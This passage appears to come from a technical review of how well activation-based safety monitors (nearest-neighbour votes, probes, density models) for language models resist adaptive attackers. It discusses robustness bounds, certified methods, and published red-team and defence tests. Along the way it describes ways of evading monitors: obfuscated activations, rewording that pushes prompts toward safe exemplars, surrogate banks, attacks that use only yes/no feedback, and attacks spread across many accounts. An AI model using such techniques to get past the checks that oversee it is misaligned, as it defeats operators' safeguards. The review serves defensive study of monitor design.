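Transformers are harder to bound because of attention. An attention layer computes a weighted average of token vectors, with weights that depend on products between the vectors. A small change to the vectors can therefore change the output more when the vectors have larger norms.

Suppose a token averages over two others, and no vector is longer than *R*. Changing one of the two by a small amount ε changes its dot product with the first token's vector by up to *R*ε, which shifts each attention weight by up to *R*ε/4. The two vectors being averaged can be 2*R* apart, so this shift can move the average by *R*²ε/2. The stretch factor is then 50 for *R* = 10 and 5,000 for *R* = 100. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite *L* if the vectors can be arbitrarily long.

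In practice, normalisation layers rescale the vectors before attention, which limits *R*. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that *L* is then finite for a single attention layer and grows at most in proportion to √n for a prompt of *n* tokens. Some inputs come close to that rate. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would raise this bound on *L* tenfold.

The growth was slower on real text. In BERT, an older language model, it roughly followed the fourth root of *n* for extracts of up to 100 tokens. In GPT-2 it was sometimes faster than √n, apparently because the vectors in longer extracts were also larger in magnitude.

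The square root appears because many tokens can attend mainly to the same one. If that token moves by ε, *n* outputs may each move by about ε, so their combined movement has a Euclidean length of about √n ε. A monitor that reads only the last token doesn't use the other outputs at that layer, but the earlier layers still process every token.

A developer could limit *L* during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* by limiting how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. A model with 145 million parameters and *L* below 10 reached 21% accuracy on web text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A constrained model that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had an upper bound on *L* of 10²⁶⁴. With r = 1, that bound guarantees an input radius of 10⁻²⁶⁴.

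The model is probably far less sensitive than this bound suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But this result doesn't guarantee small activations on other text, and an attacker can look for inputs outside the batch.

A guarantee that starts from an activation inside the model avoids most of these layers. *WARP* (2026) certifies a radius around an inner activation of a language transformer, using a bound that multiplies the constants of only two matrices. The certificate covers any movement of the activation within that radius, but it doesn't show which changes of wording keep the activation there.

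Even with a small *L*, text can't change by tiny amounts. Each token has a fixed starting vector, so replacing a token moves the input by the whole distance between the two tokens' vectors. If this distance is 1, an input radius of 0.1 doesn't cover a single replacement, and covering four requires a radius of 2. Inserting a word at the start shifts every later token, so almost every vector changes when we compare the two prompts position by position.

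### No starting point and no unit of change

Suppose someone solved these problems and could prove that no change of up to five words would get a particular harmful prompt past the monitor. The attacker could still rewrite the whole prompt, because any wording that achieves the same purpose will do.

The guarantee would cover very few of the possible wordings. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹⁰² different prompts of 20 tokens. Replacing any two tokens of one such prompt gives about 3 trillion alternatives. Most of the 10¹⁰² prompts are gibberish, but there is no reason to expect a useful rewording to be among the 3 trillion.

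Counting changed words is also a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Removing "process" from "How do I kill a Python process?" turns it into a question about killing a snake. Translating the original question into French changes nearly every word but keeps the same purpose.

A better measure would treat translations and paraphrases as small changes, and changes of purpose as large ones. But computing it would require a reliable way to recognise a prompt's purpose, which is the monitor's own task. Brau and colleagues also point out that any certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a harmful prompt's activations already lie deep among those of the safe exemplars, the monitor's wrong answer gets a large certificate.

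### Distinct activations can still be close

Research on image networks shows that very different inputs can have similar activations. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues made barely visible changes to a photograph that brought its activations close to those of an unrelated photograph. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues instead changed what an image showed while keeping the network's final outputs the same.

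Language models initially seem safer in this respect. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, different prompts produce different last-token activations. The theorem covers standard left-to-right models trained from random weights by gradient descent.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has only isolated roots. For any two prompts, some weights give different activations, so the function can't be zero for all weights. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same activations. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the probability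 that any two of them share activations is also zero. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that training doesn't move the weights into the set where prompts share activations.

They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which meant about 5 billion comparisons per model, and found none. The smallest distance between two prompts at the final layer was 0.62 in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.27 in Mistral 7B. At the first layer of the Llama model it was only 0.001.

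None of this prevents a harmful prompt's activation from being close to those of safe exemplars. The attacker only needs to get close enough to win the vote, not to match a safe prompt's activation exactly. A guarantee would require a minimum distance between the activations of prompts with different purposes, and the theorem shows only that the distance isn't zero.

In principle, the last activation identifies the whole prompt, which helps explain what goes wrong when a monitor fails. The activation contains the information even if the nearest-neighbour vote can't use it. For example, a long document with one harmful sentence has its own distinct activation, but Ronchetti's results suggest that the vote often can't separate such documents from harmless ones.

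von Strauss (2025) examined these distances more closely in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. For the pairs of prompts that the models separated least, the distance per differing token shrank as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. Part of this decline may be simple arithmetic. Two unrelated prompts differ at almost every position, so longer prompts mean dividing by a larger number.

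The same study rounded the activations to test how easily these distances fall to zero. An operator with a large bank might round them to save space. Rounding each number to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits gave 1,713 pairs of prompts identical activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly at deeper layers. If one prompt in such a pair is harmful and the other harmless, a monitor cannot distinguish them by any vote on the rounded activations at that layer.

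### Must every guardrail fail on some prompt?

Vassilev (2025) claims much more broadly in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that some prompts will get through any set of guardrails. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

The proof is about statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is more than *n* bits long". Suppose a guardrail includes a checker that accepts only valid proofs, and that it accepts a proof of such a statement for *n* = 1 million. We could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for one of the prompts, and then prints that prompt. The only part of the program that depends on *n* is the number itself, which takes about 20 bits to write. If the rest takes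 10,000 bits, the program is far shorter than a million bits. But it prints a prompt that no program this short can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker can't verify any such statement for large *n*, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

The result about proofs is sound, but it doesn't support the conclusion about guardrails. The length of the shortest program that prints a prompt is unrelated to whether a monitor flags the prompt. All the prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy already blocks. The theorem also applies to a guardrail that blocks everything, which no prompt can get past.

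Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts, but it relies on the same kind of statement. A length limit makes the number of prompts finite, so a perfect guardrail could in principle be a complete list of the harmful ones, although the list would be too long to build in practice.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a more precise conclusion about guardrails that check the programs an AI agent tries to run. No algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and no others. A guardrail could still block all the dangerous programs along with some harmless ones. This result doesn't carry over directly to prompts, but it shows why anyone claiming impossibility should consider false alarms as well as misses.

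Even a valid proof that some prompt gets through would be of little use to an operator. Static tests already show that monitors miss harmful prompts, and the operator needs to know how hard it is to find one that also gets a useful answer. An attacker who tries rewordings at random needs about five attempts on average if one in five passes, and about a million if one in a million does. An existence proof is compatible with either rate. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof does not show attackers how to find such a prompt, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their policies.

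### What certified methods for text guarantee

Some methods give guarantees about text that hold up to a limited number of edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) and *AdaptDel* (2025) both use randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Both alter the copies by deleting tokens at random.

Suppose the system deletes each token with probability 0.9 and flags a prompt if the classifier flags at least half of the shortened copies. If an attacker replaces *t* tokens, the random deletions remove all of the replaced tokens with probability 0.9ᵗ, leaving the same text as they would have without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the share of flagged copies by at most 1 − 0.9ᵗ, which is 41 percentage points for five replacements and 47 for six. If the classifier flagged 95% of the copies of the original prompt, it still flags at least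 54% after any five replacements, so the system still flags the prompt. Six replacements could lower the share to 48%, which is below the threshold.

Similar reasoning covers insertions and deletions. The operator can only estimate the 95% from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

The guarantee depends on deleting most of the text. At a deletion rate of 50%, a single replacement could lower the share by 50 points, which leaves no guarantee for this prompt. At 90%, a 20-token prompt keeps two tokens on average, and the classifier has to recognise a harmful request from what remains.

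*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) instead aims to prove that a text classifier's answer stays the same under any *k* single-character insertions, deletions or replacements. This covers typos and small deliberate misspellings, but replacing one long word can take many edits.

An operator could apply random deletion to a nearest-neighbour monitor, because smoothing works with any classifier, but it would be slow. At kNNGuard's reported 47 milliseconds per decision, processing 1,000 copies one after another would take 47 seconds. The bank would probably also need exemplars made from fragments, since ordinary exemplars may match fragments as poorly as Ronchetti's short exemplars matched long prompts.

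The result would help against someone who copies a known harmful prompt and changes a few words, but it wouldn't cover a complete rewrite or a long addition. To guarantee that a prompt with a 95% share stays flagged after any 100 added tokens, the operator would have to delete about 99.4% of the text, which on average leaves less than one token of a 120-token prompt.

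## What do tests of other activation monitors suggest about an attacker who adapts?

Proofs cover only a few of the ways to reword a prompt, so most of the evidence about adaptive attacks has to come from tests. Among the nearest-neighbour monitors described earlier, only MTK has a reported test against an informed attacker. Researchers have tested other activation monitors more thoroughly, but those monitors are mostly probes and density models, so we can apply the results to a nearest-neighbour vote only by analogy.

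A density model learns what ordinary prompts look like and flags unusual ones. The simplest kind summarises the activations of safe prompts by their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely they spread in each direction. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation *h*:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

If the coordinates vary independently, this is the straight-line distance from the average after standardising each coordinate, much as kNNGuard does.

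### How a good static result can hide a weakness

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that a language model can behave harmfully while several kinds of monitor, including probes and density models, score its activations as harmless.

The same study also ran a static test. The probes were trained on harmful requests but not on jailbreaks, and the two better types still usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, which on its own would have been good reason to trust them.

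The two results are compatible if the probes detect something that usually accompanies harmful behaviour but isn't necessary for it. Similarly, a spam filter that flags misspelt brand names can work very well until spammers learn what it flags. Ordinary jailbreaks leave the signal in place because their writers had no incentive to remove it.

Other work also suggests that the signal lasts when nobody is trying to remove it. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that some activations linked to harmfulness persist when a jailbreak succeeds. He et al. found that probes built for the original models still detected harmful intent after further training had taught the models to communicate in ciphers, with an AUROC of up to 0.9885. This shows that a large change in the text can leave the relevant part of the activations intact, but the ciphers weren't designed to fool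 the probes.

How much the 2024 finding should worry an operator depends on the attacker. The strongest results assume an attacker with more control over the model's input than someone typing a prompt has. Attacks limited to ordinary text were less successful, and Bailey and colleagues tried these on only 20 harmful requests. The text attacker could also see the monitor's scores. They didn't test an attacker who learns only whether a prompt passed, which is all that most users of a commercial model can learn.

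Monitors that used activations from the model's answer were generally more accurate and harder to fool than those that used only the last token of the prompt. Most of the nearest-neighbour monitors described earlier use the last prompt token, the weaker of the two options.

### What obfuscation costs the attacker

To look for limits, Bailey and colleagues also tested whether monitors could detect when Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, was writing SQL, a language for querying databases. SQL isn't harmful, but researchers can run the code and check whether it returns the right data, which is a stricter measure of usefulness than whether an answer looks helpful.

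The model could still write SQL while the monitors scored its activations as free of it, but more of the queries were wrong. With all four types of monitor, correctness fell as the monitors covered more of the model's 26 layers. A monitor that causes errors is useful against an attacker who wants working code, even if it flags nothing.

This is encouraging for nearest-neighbour monitors, which mostly combine votes from several layers, but the experiment covers one small model and one task. The attack may reduce the model's ability much less on harmful requests that need only a simple answer. A stronger attack might also preserve more of that ability.

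In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues tested how far activations can move from their usual position without changing the model's behaviour. They tried to make the activations almost orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal ones, but failed. The model's output was mostly incoherent by the time the cosine similarity between the altered and original activations had fallen to about 0.3, which is the similarity between two unrelated prompts in their data.

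This limit probably does little to protect a nearest-neighbour vote. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.3 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 1.18. In the earlier example, based on typical distances in kNNGuard's bank, a prompt had to move only 0.085 to change which exemplar was nearest, about a fourteenth as far. The comparison is rough because kNNGuard standardises its activations and uses 13 neighbours. But an attacker doesn't need to move an activation far if there is a point close by where most of the neighbours are safe.

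### Would a nearest-neighbour vote be harder to fool?

There is a reasonable argument that a nearest-neighbour monitor would be harder to fool than a linear probe. A linear probe passes everything on one side of a flat boundary, however little it resembles a real safe prompt. An activation passes a nearest-neighbour vote only if it is closer to particular safe exemplars than to most of the nearby harmful ones. Bailey and colleagues found some evidence that requiring resemblance is stricter, since activations that fooled their probes generally did not fool the density models.

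Of the monitors in the study, the density models are the most similar to nearest-neighbour votes, and they still failed when the attack took them into account. But either method can flag an activation that the other passes. Suppose activations lie on a line, with safe exemplars in two groups around −10 and 10, and harmful exemplars around 0. A simple density model of the safe exemplars has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 10.

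| New activation | Density model | Nearest-neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|
| At 0 | Passes it, because it equals the average | Flags it, because its neighbours are harmful |
| At 100 | Flags it, because it is ten standard deviations away | Passes it, because its nearest exemplars are safe |

The vote does better at 0 because it keeps the individual exemplars and uses the locations of the harmful ones. It does worse at 100 because it checks only which exemplars are nearest, not whether any are close. An operator could fix this by also flagging prompts that are too far from everything in the bank.

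But ordinary harmless prompts limit how strict such a rule can be. Ronchetti measured a typical distance of about 0.7, so a rule that required a distance below 0.5 would probably flag a large share of harmless traffic. The rule would have to allow larger distances, for harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. A larger bank would allow a stricter rule.

High dimensionality alone doesn't protect a monitor either. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that the density models in the 2024 study already used thousands of coordinates. Their own detector uses 15 coordinates, each measuring how closely an activation aligns with a direction associated with refusal at a particular layer and token position. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of these 15 values from those of ordinary prompts.

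The best attack by an attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between getting the model to answer and evading the detector, because getting an answer disturbs the signal the detector checks. A nearest-neighbour vote on whole activations doesn't necessarily create this conflict, since many of the coordinates may have nothing to do with refusal.

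However, the 7% comes from a first test by the people who built the detector. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also did fairly well in its first adaptive test on handwritten digits, but a better attack later reversed the result.

An operator can easily add each successful attack to the bank as a new harmful exemplar, but this may not stop new attacks. Bailey and colleagues tried the equivalent with probes, retraining them on all previous attacks. The probes learned to catch every old attack, but new ones still evaded them after 70 rounds. A nearest-neighbour monitor may learn even less from each example, because a new exemplar changes the vote only for activations near it.

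In 2024, Bailey and colleagues didn't directly attack the detector TED because it gives an optimiser no usable gradient, though they expected an attack using a suitable stand-in to work. A plain nearest-neighbour vote also gives no usable gradient. In the image studies, missing gradients hid weaknesses until someone built a better stand-in.

### The measurement that would decide

The disagreement is about where a harmful prompt's activations can fall if the prompt has to remain useful to the attacker. An operator could measure this on a real exemplar bank by comparing new harmless prompts with harmful ones that testers have revised to get past this monitor and that still get useful answers. For each prompt, the operator would record the risk score and the distances to the nearest safe and harmful exemplars.

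Requiring prompts to resemble safe exemplars gives real protection if the revised harmful prompts all stay farther from those exemplars than the harmless prompts do. If the two ranges of distance overlap, every threshold either passes some working attacks or flags some harmless prompts. For example, suppose harmless prompts are 0.5 to 0.8 away from their nearest safe exemplars and revised harmful prompts are 0.75 to 0.95 away. A limit of 0.8 passes every harmless prompt, but it also passes any attack between 0.75 and 0.8, and the attacker needs only one of these.

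*TrajGuard* (2026) measures something related for a density model. It defines a malicious region around 90% of the harmful examples in its reference set. At each layer, it calculates the smallest shift that would move a jailbreak's activation out of this region, and takes the median over many jailbreaks. The detector uses these medians to choose its eight most important layers. For a nearest-neighbour monitor, the corresponding quantity is the robustness radius of each harmful prompt. A small radius alone doesn't show that a useful rewording exists, so the operator also needs the revised prompts.

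Published plots of activation space can't replace this measurement. *TERM* (2026) plots jailbreak activations from Llama 3.1 8B and finds them spread over several regions, some close to harmless prompts. The arrangement changes with the set of harmless prompts used for comparison. The plots also compress thousands of dimensions into two, which distorts distances.

The result may also differ between layers. In Llama 2, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) finds that successful jailbreaks lie between the harmful and harmless groups at layer 5, and nearer the harmful group at layers 10 and 15. Zhang and colleagues found a drift towards safe examples in deeper layers. Both could be correct, because the first study stopped at layer 15 of 32. If so, a bank built from middle layers might separate the groups better than one built from late layers.

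### Defenders' own tests in 2026

Several teams that built monitors in 2026 also reported how they fared against attacks. *BASIS* (2026) gives one of the clearer comparisons. It uses two probes to detect prompt injections, one for whether an injection is present and one for whether it is likely to succeed. The test compares ordinary attacks with attacks tuned to the probes:

| | Ordinary attacks | Most effective tuned attack |
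|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 500 | 50 |
| Share of successful injections caught | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Share of all attempts that succeeded despite the monitor | 0.6% | 24.0% |

The last row makes the monitor's decline look worse than it was. The percentages imply that 50 of the 500 ordinary attempts would have succeeded without the monitor, which missed 3 of them, and that 45 of the 50 tuned attempts would have succeeded, of which it missed 12. The miss rate rose from 6% to 27%, and the rest of the increase in the last row came from attacks that worked better against the model itself. With only 45 successful injections, the true miss rate for the tuned attack could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 41%.

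The monitor blocked every attempt in the other tuned settings. As with MTK, an average over all the settings would make it look more robust than it is.

A second set of results, from *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026), is no longer usable. Mitra tested a probe that uses the first few tokens of the model's answer, including on attacks tuned to that probe. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported.

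The note doesn't undermine Mitra's theoretical argument that a defence which checks only whether an activation resembles a benign reference at a single layer can't detect an attack whose activation does. The argument also applies to a nearest-neighbour vote, but there it nearly restates how the vote works. It doesn't show that a harmful prompt can produce such an activation and still get a useful answer.

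*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The monitor is a small recurrent network, which updates a running summary as it processes each token's activation. Its training data contain over a million labelled passages, many of them from automated red teaming, in which one AI system repeatedly tries to get another to misbehave.

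The monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages when its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and 65.0% when the limit was 1%. At the 1% limit, it flagged 92% of the artificial harmful conversations from the red-teaming campaign and 73% of the harmful conversations recorded in deployment. A high score on machine-made attacks may therefore overstate how well a monitor detects harmful conversations with real users.

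Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks on Beam by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Without the monitor, 8.27% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.56% when counting only those the monitor didn't flag. The attacker adapted to Beam but got no feedback from the monitor, so this was a static test of the monitor.

The monitor does worse when misses are counted by behaviour instead of by attempt, and the count by behaviour matters more to a persistent attacker. The attacker tried to produce 88 kinds of harmful behaviour and succeeded at least once with 77 of them. The monitor missed about 7% of the successful attempts, but it missed at least one success for 16 of the 77 behaviours, or 21%.

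*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), another defence paper, states the same limitation. It uses probes to train models to behave less harmfully, and the trained models held up well against two standard attacks. But the paper says these attacks "cannot establish model security" because nobody adapted them to the method.

### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published tests of probes they developed for production use. Kramár and colleagues tested monitors for cyberattack requests on prompts they call adaptive. Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each plain request, and a separate check confirmed that the answer was still harmful. The final set used a single attempt per request. An earlier version with repeated attempts and feedback was not significantly better, so the set probably provides little evidence about an attacker who studies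 a particular probe.

Even so, the probe they selected for further experiments missed far more of these prompts than of the others. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each monitor missed. The last two rows are for language models that judge the prompt's text.

| Monitor | Plain requests | Known jailbreaks | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 9% | 2% | 42% |
| Probe found by automated search, early version | 9% | 42% | 28% |
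| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 11% | 34% |

The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than plain requests, perhaps because jailbreaks make a prompt look suspicious. A test on known jailbreaks could therefore make a probe look better than a test with no attacker would. The two probes' ranking on known jailbreaks was also the reverse of their ranking on the disguised requests.

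The text-based monitors also missed more of the disguised requests, so the problem isn't specific to monitors that read activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the selected probe, but it flagged twice as many short, harmless security questions (14% against 7%).

In a 2025 post about monitors that need less compute, including probes, Anthropic said it had not studied adaptive attacks aimed directly at them. Cunningham and colleagues then tested an improved probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers, people paid to look for ways around a system's safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it. This was again a static test, because the red-teamers had produced the exchanges while attacking other systems.

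People directly attacked the complete production system, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

This is much stronger evidence than a static test, but one vulnerability is too few to measure a rate precisely. The estimated rate is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. The 95% confidence interval for the new system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, so it includes the old system's rate.

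The kind of attacker matters as well. An intermediate version of the system, which had no probe, also withstood universal attacks during Anthropic's paid red-teaming programme, but experts outside the programme later found universal attacks that worked, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The result for the production system also can't be credited to the probe alone. When an exchange gets a second check, the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two make more independent errors than a pair of text classifiers does, so one may still catch an attacker who fools the other. A nearest-neighbour monitor used alone would not have this benefit.

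## Does hiding the bank, limiting queries or adding a second signal protect the monitor?

Anthropic's production system is hard to fool partly because an attacker must get past two different checks. An operator can also add a second check to a nearest-neighbour monitor, hide its bank, or limit what outsiders learn from their queries. How much these measures help depends on what the attacker already knows, and each has drawbacks for the operator.

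### Secret, private and changing banks

Someone who has the encoder, the exemplars and the threshold can score draft prompts in private. Hiding the exemplars prevents this only if outsiders can't build a similar bank. Often they can, because many banks, including Ronchetti's, come from public datasets. A substitute bank of 100 other prompts from the same datasets would represent the same population.

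Whether an attack on the surrogate also works on the hidden bank depends on why it worked. Suppose the monitor takes a plain majority vote with *k* = 13, and 20% of the population near a prompt is harmful. About 99.3% of randomly drawn banks would then give a safe majority, so a prompt that passes the surrogate will almost certainly pass the hidden bank too. If 80% of the nearby population is harmful, only 0.7% of banks would give a safe majority, through an accident of sampling. An attacker who knows the bank can search for these accidental gaps, but a gap in the surrogate will rarely exist in the hidden bank.

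Keeping the bank secret therefore helps against attacks that depend on which examples happened to be sampled, but does little against a harmful prompt that the encoder places among mostly safe ones. For image classifiers, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes attacks prepared on a surrogate as surprisingly effective, though not always successful. An operator can estimate the risk from surrogate attacks by building several banks from the same source and counting how often they agree on borderline prompts.

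Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows a system's design. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, named after the cryptographer who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if everything except a key becomes public. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

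An operator can quickly replace a small bank like that of Abdelfattah and colleagues, given a supply of labelled prompts that outsiders don't have. Whether a bank meets the second condition is less clear. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that outsiders can approximate a commercial guardrail's behaviour from its answers. An attacker who can imitate the monitor's decisions may not need to know the exemplars.

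A private bank, written in-house or taken from the operator's own traffic, makes an attacker's surrogate less accurate because the attacker has to guess which population the exemplars came from. However, the operator pays for the labelling, and outside researchers can't check the labels. If the operator also rotates the bank, an attack that relies on an accidental gap will probably stop working when the exemplars change, but one that lands where most of the population is safe will probably keep working.

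The operator could also draw a new bank for every request, for example 100 exemplars from a pool of 1,000. The attacker then can't know which exemplars the monitor will use, but can resubmit the prompt. A prompt with a 20% chance of passing on each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five. Reusing the same draw for identical text would make exact repeats useless, but the attacker could still get a new draw by slightly rewording the prompt.

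*The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a similar idea for image classifiers, in which the detector checks a randomly chosen subset of the activations and the choice serves as a key. A vendor can give two customers different keys, so an attack developed against one product doesn't work on the other. But an attacker who knows all the possible keys can try to defeat them together. When Wang, Chen and colleagues experimented with images, hiding which layer voted stopped helping once the attack targeted both candidate layers. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and Marson, 2018) also found that randomised defences did not deter an attacker with full knowledge.

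*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) points out that randomness can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In the example above, each vote uses only a tenth of the operator's labelled exemplars.

### What the monitor's replies reveal

Suppose a monitor flags drafts that score above 0.5, and an attacker submits four that score 0.92, 0.81, 0.66 and 0.45. An attacker who sees the scores knows that each revision helped, while one who sees only the monitor's decisions learns that the first three drafts failed and the fourth passed. Hiding scores does little harm, because most users don't need them. Chen and colleagues consider returning only decisions the most realistic setting for image classifiers, and report some evidence that returning scores makes attacks harder to detect.

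Hiding scores slows an attacker down but may not stop them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that yes-or-no answers were enough to defeat safeguards at two leading companies, but only after about 660,000 queries for one and 800,000 for the other. The Institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

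If the monitor flags half of 660,000 queries and the operator closes an account after 100 flags, the attacker needs 3,300 accounts. This is expensive but possible for a well-funded group. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, cites Anthropic's report of a campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models. If the monitor has a 1% false positive rate, the same rule would close the account of a customer who sent 10,000 harmless prompts, so a ban should depend on the share of flagged prompts as well as their number.

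Blocking a prompt always reveals something, because the attacker gets no useful answer. A standard refusal at least hides whether the model refused or the monitor blocked the prompt. To hide the decision completely, the operator has to let the attacker have the answer and investigate later. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so that the ban reveals less about which query triggered it.

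None of this helps against someone who prepares the whole attack on a surrogate bank and submits only the finished prompt, because there are no trial queries for the operator to limit or notice.

### Linking attempts across sessions

An attacker who uses trial queries usually sends many similar ones. A stateful monitor records earlier queries and looks for such patterns. Chen and colleagues' image detector stores each account's recent queries and computes the average distance from each new query to the *k* nearest stored ones. A very small average suggests that someone is gradually changing one image. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

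Harmless users also send similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. A company that sends a language model the same template with different customer names would pose the same problem. The attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), detectors that keep a separate record for each account are easy to defeat because accounts are cheap, so some later detectors compare each query with those from all users.

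*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for language-model agents. A standard monitor first scores each request. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding and adds it to the cluster with the most similar earlier requests, regardless of which accounts sent them. If a cluster collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they are part of an attack.

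Brown and colleagues first tested the monitor on simulated traffic containing cyberattacks split among several accounts. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
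| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |

The extra check added little delay for about 99% of requests. The 1.5% false-alarm rate is a larger problem, because it is about 30 times the share of exchanges that Anthropic's production system flags. The monitor also caught fewer attacks when attacks made up a smaller share of the traffic, and on a large service they could be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

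Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They knew how it worked and could see its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to mislead the language model that reads the clusters. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they broke a harmful task into steps within one conversation, although with so few sessions the 95% confidence interval extends down to 88%. These two results cover less than a quarter of the sessions.

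The exercise revealed two weaknesses. Superficial changes in wording could split one attack across neighbouring clusters and delay the review, and ambiguous requests stayed in the record too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consider several related clusters at once, remove duplicates and show the language model only the most suspicious entries. They also found that the record helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack under different user names. This is encouraging for nearest-neighbour monitors, since someone who revises a prompt to get past a bank is likely to leave a similar set of variants.

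Khilar studied a harder version of the problem, in which many accounts jointly copy a model and no payment or network data connect them. A monitor can detect such a group only if the group stands out more than the most unusual group of ordinary users in the same week. Suppose a school class sends queries that look exactly like an attack in 10% of weeks. A monitor that caught half of such attacks would raise a false alarm in half of those weeks, or 5% of all weeks. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch at most 10% of the attacks.

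On real chat traffic, Khilar's best detectors caught simple copying campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. But the attackers held at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When they held 2.5% or less, no detector both kept false alarms low and caught many campaigns, and an attacker with 50 of 100,000 accounts would hold only 0.05%. Customers running a standard benchmark from several accounts triggered one detector in about 80% of weeks. Other evidence helps a great deal. When Khilar identified 30% of the attacking accounts for the method, as payment records might, it found 96–100% of the group, although this test used ideal thresholds and assumed the group's size was known.

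### When live traffic feeds the bank

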